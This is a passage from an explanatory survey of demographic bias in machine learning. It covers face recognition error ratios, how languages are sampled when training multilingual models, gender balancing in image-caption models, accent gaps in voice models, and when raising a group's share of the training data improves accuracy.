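- about 2.9 times as frequent for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

The best system falsely matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons and West African women over 65 about once in 50. The chance of at least one false match rises with the number of comparisons. In a search through 100 photographs of people of the same sex, age group and origin, it would be 0.7% for the men and 87% for the women if each comparison were independent. Some products search in other ways, and NIST tests those separately.

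False non-match rates vary much less between groups than false match rates do. NIST attributes false non-matches mainly to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or pictures taken from the wrong height for very tall or short travellers. Better cameras and lighting can reduce these errors without new training data. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause.

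Algorithms from East Asia tend to recognise East Asian faces better than Western algorithms do, while Western ones do better on Caucasian faces. This is further evidence that training data matter. The Federation of American Scientists considers it clear that extreme imbalance in training data produces biased results, but less clear how much of the gap in modern systems comes from imbalance. It adds that if one group is more numerous among the photographs a system searches, its members will produce more false matches, whatever data the network was trained on.

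### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, and the relative gap is their ratio. In the Dutch speech tests, the two moved in opposite directions. If a new version of a system halves every group's error rate, the absolute gap halves too, but the relative gap stays the same.

In Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiments, every group's error rate was lower with the larger training set than with the balanced one, but the relative gap between groups grew. The error rate fell from 5.2% to 3.3% for African faces and from 3.0% to 1.0% for Caucasian faces. The absolute gap changed little, from 2.1 to 2.3 points, but the ratio of the two error rates rose from 1.7 to 3.3.

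For a person unlocking a phone, the absolute error rate matters most, since two errors in a billion attempts are hardly worse than one. The ratio between groups' error rates is still useful because the ratio on easy tests may predict the ratio on hard ones. In NIST's tests, the best system for matching police photographs missed about one correct match in 500, but about one in 30 when it compared visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk. If a group's false match rate is 23 times another's on clean portraits, and the ratio stays similar on blurred surveillance images, where errors are far more common, the absolute gap could be large. False matches on such images have led to wrongful arrests. More accurate systems can also cause more errors in total if organisations use them more widely.

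Evidence from surveillance images is scarce because few sets of them come with known identities and group labels. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight recognisers on synthetic faces from 18 ancestry groups. On CCTV and video footage, the order of the groups was consistent across all eight recognisers. False matches were two to three times as common as average for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces, and very rare for European ones. Tests on real faces confirmed the direction of the bias, but its size depended on the image generator and on image quality.

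### How far the ratios can be trusted

NIST's ratios have several weaknesses. Narrowly defined groups, such as West African women over 65, supply fewer comparisons, which makes their error rates less certain, and dividing one uncertain rate by another adds to the uncertainty. Cameras and lighting may differ between countries. A visa photograph filed under the wrong name can count as a false match, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. Region of birth is also a rough substitute for race. NIST's description of its table gives the African region in this comparison as East Africa, but the Federation of American Scientists gives it as West Africa, so it is unclear which region the factor of 23 refers to.

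Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the federation that in practice the company finds that racial groups differ by a factor of about 1.5. This figure is unpublished and comes from a seller of the technology. It may be compatible with NIST's ratios, because the ratio depends heavily on the threshold and on which pairs of people the tester compares. In the bell-curve example, moving the threshold from four standard deviations to two would cut the ratio between groups B and A from about 22 to 5.

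### An uneven trend across vendors

The federation also looked at how the ratios have changed over time for the eight companies that had a system among the 20 most accurate and had submitted at least four versions to NIST. For each company, it computed the correlation between time and three ratios of false match rates: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and older to younger people.

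All three ratios fell over time for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing. They rose for SenseTime, and the other four companies had mixed results. Absolute gaps shrank even for companies whose relative gaps did not, because their systems became more accurate overall. A correlation over a few versions is weak evidence about any one company, but the differences between companies suggest that large ratios are avoidable.

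Klare said that NIST's tests had helped the company identify gaps between racial groups and take steps to reduce them. Companies generally do not publish what their training sets contain or how they changed from one version to the next, so outsiders cannot tell whether the vendors that improved did so by collecting more varied faces, training differently, or both.

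## Rebalancing languages and groups in the training of large models

Some developers of language models publish what their training sets contain, unlike most face recognition companies. A language model is a network that learns to predict text, mostly from web pages, which are far more plentiful in some languages than in others. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 28.8 trillion characters in about 100 languages, of which 46.6% is English, 0.26% Hindi and about 0.001% Yoruba. When Chung and colleagues trained models on a similar collection in its natural proportions, the loss on new text stayed much higher for Yoruba than for English, and larger models did little to close the gap.

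### Raising each share to a power

Equal shares for all languages could mean repeating the text of the smallest ones hundreds of times, so developers usually choose something between equal and natural shares. If language $l$ makes up a share $p_l$ of the text, training draws from it with probability

$$q_l=\frac{p_l^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Papers often give the "temperature" $\tau=1/\alpha$ instead. A power of 1 keeps the natural shares, and a power of 0 makes them all equal.

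Suppose one language has 1,000,000 documents and another has 10,000. If training samples each language in proportion to its document count raised to the power 0.3, the 100-to-1 ratio between them falls to $100^{0.3}$, or about 4 to 1.

| Power | Small language's share | Uses of each of its documents | Uses of each document in the large language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.8% | 3.9 | 0.97 |
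| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | 51 | 0.51 |

The multilingual models mBERT and XLM-E used a power of 0.7, XLM used 0.5, and XLM-R and mT5 used 0.3. With mT5's settings, training repeats the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times.

As with oversampling a small group of images, a large enough network memorises examples repeated on this scale. At a power of 0.3, Chung and colleagues saw no obvious overfitting to Yoruba in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, a little at 3.7 billion and a lot at 13 billion. The smallest model also overfitted when trained for longer. Repetition can also expose private details in the repeated pages, and it uses up training time that could go to new text. The damage may spread to other languages too. Chung and colleagues cite a finding that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times can hurt a model as much as halving the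 model's size.

### Capping the repeats

A single power has to settle both the balance among the big languages and the number of repeats for the small ones, and no value may suit both. UniMax, the method Chung and colleagues propose, handles them separately. The developer fixes the total amount of training text and the maximum number of times, $N$, that training may use any document. The procedure then takes the languages in order, from the smallest to the largest:

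1. Divide the remaining budget equally among the languages still waiting.
2. If an equal share would use the current language's text more than $N$ times, allot it exactly $N$ times its text. Otherwise allot it the equal share.
3. Subtract that amount from the budget and move to the next language.

Suppose three languages have 1,000,000, 100,000 and 10,000 documents, the training budget is 150,000 documents, and each document can be used only once ($N=1$). An equal share would be 50,000 documents, but the smallest language has only 10,000, so it contributes all of them and the other two contribute 70,000 each. Sampling languages in proportion to their size raised to the power 0.3 would instead give the largest language 57% of the budget and use each document of the smallest about twice.

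On a test of questions about a passage, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 83.8 in Bengali with natural shares, 86.6 with a power of 0.3 and 89.5 with UniMax. Its English scores were 79.1, 77.8 and 78.1, although English fell from about 48% of the training text with natural shares to about 1% with UniMax. Its Russian score fell from 82.9 to 81.0. Because the questions differ between languages, scores can be compared within a language but not between languages. Allowing each document to be used five or ten times instead of once made little difference and slightly lowered the average score.

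Chung and colleagues also released umT5, a family of open models trained on a trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), and documented the language mix. The table gives each language's percentage of the training text, next to the percentages that the other two rules would have produced.

| Language | Available text (billion characters) | Natural share | Power of 0.3 | UniMax |
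|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,396 | 46.58 | 5.75 | 3.22 |
| Arabic | 252 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 3.22 |
| Hindi | 75 | 0.26 | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Bengali | 34 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Swahili | 4.1 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Yoruba | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Compared with the power rule, the cap gives a larger share to languages in the middle of the list, roughly from Indonesian (51 billion characters) up to German (1.8 trillion). The smallest languages get a smaller share because their text runs out. This may do them little harm, since the extra share under the power rule consisted of repeated text. In the question-answering test, Swahili scored 86.6 with UniMax and 86.2 with the power rule, even though UniMax used less Swahili.

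Chung and colleagues divided each language's share of mT5's training text by its share of the world's native speakers. The ratio ranged from one seventh to more than 900. The most under-represented languages were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, each with at least 50 million native speakers. Chung and colleagues leave open whether a fair mix should give equal weight to each language or to each speaker.

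### Own text, a larger model or a related language

A developer who has used all the Swahili text on the web can still enlarge the model or rely on what it learns from other languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured all of these effects in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on a language with

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}.$$

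Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the floor, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers. $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective amount of text. It counts the language's own tokens in full and adds those of other languages at a discount, much as Rolf and colleagues' formula credits a group with everyone's examples. Repeated text counts for less and less. If a language has $U$ unique tokens and training uses $D>U$, they are worth

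$$U\left[1+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right].$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, for example, using a text 20 times would be worth only three times as much as using it once.

Longpre and colleagues also fitted the formula separately for models trained on one language. The next table gives estimates, based on those fits, of how much the loss would fall if a developer doubled either the amount of text or the size of the model, starting from a model with 2 billion parameters and one pass over all the text in their collection.

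| Language | Unique tokens | Fall in loss from twice the text | Fall in loss from a model twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.20 | 0.04 |

For Hindi and Swahili, new text would help four or five times as much as a larger model. These estimates are rough, particularly for Swahili, because its fitted floor of zero is implausible.

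To measure what one language gains from another, Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal parts of two languages and compared them with a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens to match the monolingual one. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay, helped one another. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the average pair scored below zero, meaning that the second language did some harm. The harm was smaller when the two languages shared a script (−0.23, compared with −0.39 when they did not) and when the model was larger.

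The evidence is weakest for the smallest languages. The direct measurements cover ten languages, of which Hindi is one of the smallest. Longpre and colleagues predicted the other scores from experiments that needed less computation, including those for Urdu and Pashto, which appeared to do badly with every partner language. Adding English may not reliably help either. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier study of 22 languages in which English was one of four whose inclusion lowered the others' results overall.

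Adding languages to a model takes surprisingly little extra text, provided that the model grows too. For $K$ languages with equal shares, Longpre and colleagues multiplied the model-size term in their loss formula by $K^{0.11}$, because more languages share the same parameters, and the data term by $K^{-0.04}$, because training on one language slightly improves the others. By this fit, a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language, to keep the same loss on each. The calculation ignores repeated text, so it doesn't apply to a language whose text has run out.

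A developer who wants a model for one small language can also take a finished multilingual model and continue training it on that language. Longpre and colleagues found this better than training from scratch for budgets below about 144 billion tokens, far more than Hindi or Swahili has. The same approach works for speech. In *AfriVox*, Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026) found large performance gaps in existing speech models, even for African languages that those models officially support. They then fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-Omni on three Nigerian languages and cut its word error rate by up to 54%.

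### Balancing men and women in a billion captioned pictures

Developers can balance social groups at the same scale if software can recognise the groups. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. They trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image-caption pairs from the web. Software inferred each person's apparent gender and occupation from the picture and caption.

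Their algorithm gives every pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. Let $s$ be 1 if the pair shows a woman, $y$ be 1 if it shows a given occupation, and $\pi$ be the target share of women. The weights have to satisfy, within a small tolerance,

$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\approx 0\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\approx 0.$$

The first condition sets the overall share of women and the second sets it within the occupation. If the target is one half and 90 of 100 pictures of pilots show men, the algorithm keeps the ten pictures of women and about ten of those of men. Across the whole dataset, it discarded only about 10% of the pairs.

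Balancing reduced two kinds of bias, which responded to it differently:

- Without balancing, the models tended to favour one gender when labelling pictures that gave no evidence of either. More training data did not help, but balanced data did. Even when balanced data made up only the last 10% of training, the bias changed a great deal, so a developer can correct this bias by fine-tuning.
- The models also linked occupations to a gender. This bias fell only gradually, according to how much of the training used balanced data, and it made no difference whether the balanced data came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning is therefore a weak remedy.

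Also balancing related objects, such as computers and briefcases, reduced the first bias further but made the second worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

A larger experiment used ten billion examples and a newer version of the method called SigLIP. The researchers showed the model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which one was, say, the nurse. For the most stereotyped occupation, balancing reduced the gap between how often the model chose each gender from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. Most of the association remained, and some of it may come from links that the balancing did not cover.

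Because balancing removed pictures of people, the models initially got better at classifying objects but worse at finding the right caption for a photograph, a task where the photographs often show people. With SigLIP and a filter that removed poorly matched captions, balancing slightly improved both. Balancing did not make the models significantly worse at telling men from women.

The effect of reweighting can fade in networks that fit all their training data, but these large models are trained with only a few passes over billions of examples. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough for fair behaviour, and they recommend combining it with other remedies. Their experiments concern stereotypes and do not show whether the models became more accurate for women or for men.

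### Why a dialect is harder to rebalance than a language

All of these methods require a group label for each example, and even language labels can be poor. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in the popular mC4 collection were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages and 10% were not language. They therefore kept only documents whose language the identification software had labelled with at least 95% confidence. This removed 86% of the Welsh text, 85% of the Sindhi and 84% of the Luxembourgish, and it is unclear how much of the removed text was correctly labelled.

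Text is usually not labeled by dialect. Software that identifies languages marks a page as English without recording whether the writer used Nigerian or African American English. Web pages seldom state the writer's class or ethnicity either, and many people write in a dialect to friends and in the standard language at work. Without labels, a developer cannot calculate a dialect's share of the training data or rebalance it by raising that share to a power.

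Filters can also remove a dialect without anyone noticing. A confidence threshold is likely to discard text with unusual spellings or a mixture of languages. Lists of offensive words can also remove legitimate text. Chung and colleagues found that mC4's lists rejected many harmless Chinese pages because some entries also occur inside ordinary words. Correcting the lists more than doubled the amount of Chinese text. The researchers could see the problem because they had a count of Chinese pages, but most dialects have no such count.

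For speech, developers need to know each speaker's accent, which usually means asking. Stretching or compressing existing recordings does not supply the missing accents.

### Accent and dialect gaps in current models

Commercial voice models still have performance gaps between accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports the percentage of spoken questions that two of these models, from OpenAI and Google, answered correctly.

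| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian English | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish-accented | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1 | 89.8 |

The largest gaps are 5.7 and 4.8 percentage points, well beyond the margin of error of about one point. Speakers with a Mandarin accent received nearly twice as many wrong answers as speakers with a General American accent. Outsiders cannot tell from a test like this whether a shortage of accented recordings caused the difference.

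Evidence about the quality of the answers is less consistent. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), an automatic judge compared answers to speakers with different accents, and answers to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of the comparisons. The answers differed more in helpfulness than in respectfulness, where 88% of the comparisons ended in a tie. But when the judge picked the best and worst answers from small sets, the results for no accent differed significantly from those for mainstream American English. *VIBE* (2026) found accent effects that recurred in a second collection of recordings and were strongest in requests for advice and weakest in reviews of job candidates. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that nine models were fairly robust to the speaker's gender but highly sensitive to the language.

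Models can also judge writers by their dialect. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that won a best paper award at the 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They wrote 260 sets of equivalent sentences in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models assessed the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and the researchers measured how strongly each model linked the text to words such as "reliable" or "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Earlier studies had compared only the two American varieties, so they could not easily separate the effects of race and prestige.

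Training on more text in a dialect would probably help a model understand it. It might not change the model's judgements of the dialect's speakers, which could come from what other people have written about them.

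## When a larger share of the data does not help a group

Developers can raise a group's share of the training data by rebalancing the set or by collecting more examples from that group. This does not always make the model more accurate on the group. In several studies accuracy hardly changed, and in a few cases it fell.

### Men and women in medical images

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays from two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. For each disease, they built training sets of the same size, with one image per patient, in which women made up 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients. They tested every model on equal numbers of men and women.

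Each sex's share of the training data affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but it was not the only cause of the gap. In most cases, models did not consistently perform better on whichever sex dominated the training set. On the NIH dataset, they detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men than in women even after training on women alone.

Much of the gap between women and men seems to come from the NIH test data, perhaps from wrong labels, which Weng and colleagues judged more common there. More X-rays of women in the training set would not correct that. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on, and the pneumothorax gap was reversed on CheXpert. Breast tissue seemed a plausible cause because it can leave the lungs underexposed, but the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every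 image.

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, studied software that outlines organs in abdominal CT scans. They trained one model only on men and another only on women, and tested each on both sexes. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the software's outline and the reference outline, divided by the combined size of the two. Across two collections of scans and four organs, they made 16 comparisons between a model trained on the patients' own sex and one trained on the other. The scores differed by less than 3% in 12 of them.

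The main exception was men's kidneys in one collection, on which the model scored about 6% lower when it had trained only on women. In the other collection, the model scored 1.25% higher on women's left kidneys when it had trained only on men, a small but statistically significant difference. Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety in the images matters more than the patients' recorded sex. In the first collection, kidney volumes had a standard deviation of 80 mL in men and 69 mL in women, so a set of men may teach the model a wider range of shapes. The evidence is a loose correlation across a small number of training sets.

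### How a model represents two groups

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general explanation called the latent separation hypothesis. Latent separation is the distance between a model's internal representations of two groups, among examples with the same label. According to the hypothesis, a group's accuracy depends on its share of the training data only to the extent that the model represents it differently from the other group.

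The last layer of a network draws a boundary through the space of representations. Suppose the network places men and women with fluid around the lungs in one region of that space, and healthy men and women in another. A boundary fitted to men then also works for women, so replacing men with women in the training set changes little. If the network places sick women somewhere else, it needs examples of women to learn where the boundary should run near them.

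Alloula and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, where they knew what a good model should ignore. A small network classified digits as even or odd. They coloured half of the images red and half green, and also grouped the digits into low and high values. Colour is irrelevant to the task, so a good network represents a red 3 and a green 3 alike. Value matters because the network has to recognise a 3 to classify it as odd, and training on high digits doesn't teach it to do that.

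They then fine-tuned the network on 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Accuracy on red and green digits hardly depended on their shares, even when a colour was missing from the fine-tuning data or made up all of it. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share approached zero. The measured separation between low and high digits was 0.17. The separation between colours was about half that, close to the separation between two random halves of the data.

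### The theorem

The distance in these measurements is the total variation distance. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_S\,|P(S)-Q(S)|,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any region $S$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Two bell curves of equal width have a distance of about 0.20 if their centres lie half a standard deviation apart, and 0.68 if they lie two standard deviations apart.

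Suppose that, within each label, the representations of the two groups have a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Take two models that share the same early layers and differ only in the last one, because they were fine-tuned on different mixes of the groups. Write $\mathrm{Acc}'$ and $\mathrm{Acc}''$ for their balanced accuracies on everybody, and $\mathrm{Acc}'_a$ and $\mathrm{Acc}''_a$ for those on group $a$. Alloula and colleagues prove that

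$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a-\mathrm{Acc}''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}'-\mathrm{Acc}''|.$$

The proof is short:

1. For each label, the last layer assigns some region of the representation space to that label.
2. A group's accuracy on the label is the probability that its representations fall into that region.
3. The two groups' probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for any region, so the accuracy on group $a$ differs from the accuracy on everybody by at most $\varepsilon$.
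4. This holds for both models. Going from the group's accuracy under the first model to the overall accuracy, across to the second model's overall accuracy and back to the group adds up to the bound.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and the two models are 80% and 79% accurate overall, the group's accuracy can change by at most 7 points. In the experiments, overall accuracy barely varied with the mix, so the separation accounted for nearly all of the bound.

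The theorem proves only that a group's share of the data matters little when separation is low, not the other half of the hypothesis, that it matters a lot when separation is high. The bound is also loose. For most attributes it allowed changes of up to 25 points, far more than occurred.

Alloula and colleagues also measure a substitute for the quantity in the theorem. They compare the groups one feature at a time and average the distances over up to 1,024 features. The distance between the full representations is at least as large as this average and may be much larger, so putting the average into the formula gives no strict guarantee. The evidence for the hypothesis on real data comes from the experiments.

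### Which attributes mattered on real data

Alloula and colleagues ran the same 11 mixes on chest X-rays (to detect fluid around the lungs), photographs of skin lesions (to detect malignant ones) and online comments (to detect toxic ones). The table shows how much a group's balanced accuracy changes as its share rises from 0% to 100%, estimated by fitting a straight line and averaging over the two groups. These results come from fine-tuning the whole network.

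| Data | Groups | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions | Which collection the image came from | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Women or men | 5.8 |
| Comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 |
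| Comments | Gender mentioned or not | 2.3 |

The same attribute can matter in one task and not in another. A patient's sex made almost no difference for fluid around the lungs but a difference of nearly 6 points for skin lesions. Alloula and colleagues also split each dataset at random as a control. The random split changed the skin lesion result by −1.0 points, so effects of about one point on that task may be due to chance.

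Across the attributes, separation correlated with the effect of a group's share in all three datasets, and the correlation held with two other measures of distance. When the researchers fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Training from scratch made the loss about ten times as sensitive to a group's share as retraining only the last layer did. Each dataset had only 5 to 11 attributes, so any single correlation is uncertain.

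Three older explanations did less well:

- A group may gain most if it was rare in the original training data. This did not correlate significantly with the gains in any dataset. Patients with support devices such as tubes were rare in the chest X-rays, yet more of them did not reduce the loss.
- A group may gain most if the model starts out inaccurate on it. This correlated with the gains for X-rays (0.52) and comments (0.93) but not for skin lesions.
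- A group may gain most if its labels are very unevenly divided, for instance with few positive cases. This correlated strongly for comments but not for the other two datasets.

For the comments, a developer could have predicted the gains well from the group's starting accuracy alone. Latent separation has the advantage of working in every dataset tried, but the evidence comes from only three tasks with two possible answers each.

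To test whether separation causes the effect, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty during pretraining on chest X-rays that pulled the groups' average representations together within each label. The estimated separation fell by 13%, and the effect of a group's share fell from about 1 point to zero. This supports a causal link, but overall accuracy also dropped from 79.4% to 73.7%, a much larger change than the effect the penalty removed.

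### View and scanner before sex and race

Alloula and colleagues studied two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which other organisations had each trained on more than a million images. They measured how strongly the models separated groups of patients in a public collection of chest X-rays. Imaging attributes, such as the view and the type of scanner, separated the images most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex.

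Balancing the fine-tuning data by X-ray view or procedure raised mean subgroup accuracy by about 3 percentage points in both models, though one chart caption for the same experiments gives 2. Balancing by sex or race did little. A hospital with a limited labelling budget would therefore do better to look for X-rays of the missing view than for a more even mix of men and women.

The advice covers a narrow range of cases. Most of the experiments fine-tune a pretrained model, every attribute has only two groups, and the total amount of data stays fixed while the mix changes. The effects are mostly small. The method doesn't yield a target such as 35% women, and Alloula and colleagues warn that such a precise target would probably be unreliable. For the chest X-rays, they also tried using Rolf and colleagues' scaling formula instead of a straight line to describe how a group's loss depends on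 its share of the data, but the parameters were unstable, and some had standard deviations several times their own size.

Measuring with coarse groups can also hide effects within them. A model that is insensitive to the mix of white and non-white patients may still be sensitive to the share of one ethnic group among the non-white patients. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the method to justify not investing in data about marginalised groups.

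### Causes that balancing can and cannot separate

Balancing can change more than a group's share of the data. On the benchmarks where it works well, such as Waterbirds, its purpose is to break a link between an attribute and the label. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses causal graphs to determine when this succeeds. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second.

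Let $Y$ be the label and $Z$ the attribute. Joint balancing gives each example the weight

$$w(y,z)=\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}.$$

If the two labels are equally common and so are the two values of the attribute, but 45% of the examples combine label 0 with attribute 0, those examples get a weight of $0.25/0.45=0.56$. The 5% that combine label 0 with attribute 1 get a weight of $0.25/0.05=5$. After weighting, the attribute predicts the label no better than chance.

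In the simplest graph, an unobserved cause $U$, such as the way somebody collected the data, influences both the label and the attribute:

$$\text{shape}\leftarrow Y\leftarrow U\rightarrow Z\rightarrow\text{colour}.$$

Schrouff and colleagues built this case from handwritten digits with a strip of red or blue noise at the top. The model had to tell small digits from large ones, and the strip's colour matched the right answer in more than 90% of training images. The digit's shape comes from the label and the strip's colour from the attribute, so colour and label are connected only through $U$, and balancing removes that connection.

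In the second graph, the label also influences the colour:

$$Y\rightarrow\text{colour}\leftarrow Z.$$

Here the strip is blue, say, if either the label or the attribute is 1, and red if both are 0. Balancing makes the four combinations of label and attribute equally common, but red strips still appear only with label 0, so the model can still learn that red means label 0. In a test set where the colour depends on the attribute alone, examples with label 1 and attribute 0 have red strips, and a model that relies on the colour gets all of them wrong.

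The table gives accuracy on test images in which the label and the attribute are unrelated, in percent.

| Training data | All test images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| First graph, not balanced | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| First graph, balanced | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Second graph, balanced | 67.2 | 0.0 |

Schrouff and colleagues prove that the best model for the balanced data stays equally accurate however strongly label and attribute are linked where the model is used, if two conditions hold. The genuine features must not depend on the attribute once the label is known, and the other features must be related to the label only through the attribute. The second graph violates the second condition because the colour depends directly on the label.

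Balancing can also fail when a third factor is linked to the label. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position was also linked to the label, and then balanced only by the colour of the strip. Accuracy was 76.9% on data like the training set but 64.7% on test images where the position of the cross was unrelated to the label. Similarly, balancing X-rays by sex may leave in place a link between diagnosis and hospital.

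Few developers have a complete causal graph, so Schrouff and colleagues tried to identify the problem from a model's behaviour on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. With 4,096 training images, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% but did not clearly reduce the difference in error rates between genders, so poor representations were not the whole problem. When they trained on the unbalanced data with a penalty that makes predictions independent of gender among people with the same hair colour, worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. In the digit experiments, this penalty had helped in the second graph and hurt when a third factor was present. They infer from this pattern that another attribute, perhaps one nobody recorded, probably links the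 label and gender in CelebA, but they did not find it.

Balancing can also interfere with a penalty designed for the original data. When the features cause the label, as when the text of a review determines how helpful readers find it, balancing can create a new dependence between the genuine features and the attribute. The penalty then removes useful information. In tests on Amazon reviews, models trained with the penalty alone were more accurate than models trained with both the penalty and balancing.

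### Equal shares are one good mix among many

Even when a larger share of the data helps a group, an equal split may not be the best mix. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues simulated two groups and randomly flipped a growing fraction of the women's training labels, which made the task harder to learn for women. When no labels were flipped, equal shares gave the smallest gap. As the fraction rose, the mix with the smallest gap contained more and more women, and it also gave the highest overall accuracy. This makes sense because random label errors cancel out as examples accumulate, so the group with the worse labels needs more examples. On real chest X-rays, training on a set with 40% men gave only a slightly smaller gap than training on a balanced one.

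Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, examined how many mixes do about as well as a balanced one. They assumed that each group's representations form a Gaussian cloud and calculated the test accuracy for 117,649 mixes of four groups. The balanced mix reached 92.1% when they weighted the groups equally in testing. The best tenth of all mixes, more than 11,000, reached at least 91.8%, and many of these were far from balanced.

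Their formulas also give the direction in which a small change to the current mix would raise accuracy fastest, and from many starting mixes that direction is not towards equal shares. A developer can compute it from an estimate of how well the features separate the labels and the attribute, without training a model on every mix. The formulas assume that the data form Gaussian clouds, but Pan and colleagues report that the directions also worked on image and text data.

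### When new data brings a new shortcut

So far the total amount of data has stayed fixed and only the mix has changed. Developers who buy or borrow data increase the total, and the new examples often come from another place. These examples add information, but the model can also learn patterns from them that don't hold for the people it will serve.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a hospital. They trained one model on data from one hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second, then tested both models on the two hospitals together. This should have been the ideal case, because the added data came from one of the test hospitals. They divided the X-rays into four groups by hospital and by whether the disease was present. In 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diseases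 (43%), adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy.

The likely cause is a difference in base rates, the share of patients who have the disease. In CheXpert, 40% of images show fluid around the lungs, but in the Spanish collection PadChest only 6% do. A model trained on either collection alone cannot use the hospital as a clue, but in the combined data an image that looks like CheXpert is nearly seven times as likely to show fluid as one that looks like PadChest. Networks easily recognise hospitals from details such as scanner settings. Compton and colleagues found that networks trained to detect diseases could often tell apart even hospitals that were absent from their training data.

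A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut for predicting the disease should become more accurate on sick patients from the hospital where the disease is common and on healthy patients from the other hospital, and less accurate on everyone else. Of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, 37 had this pattern.

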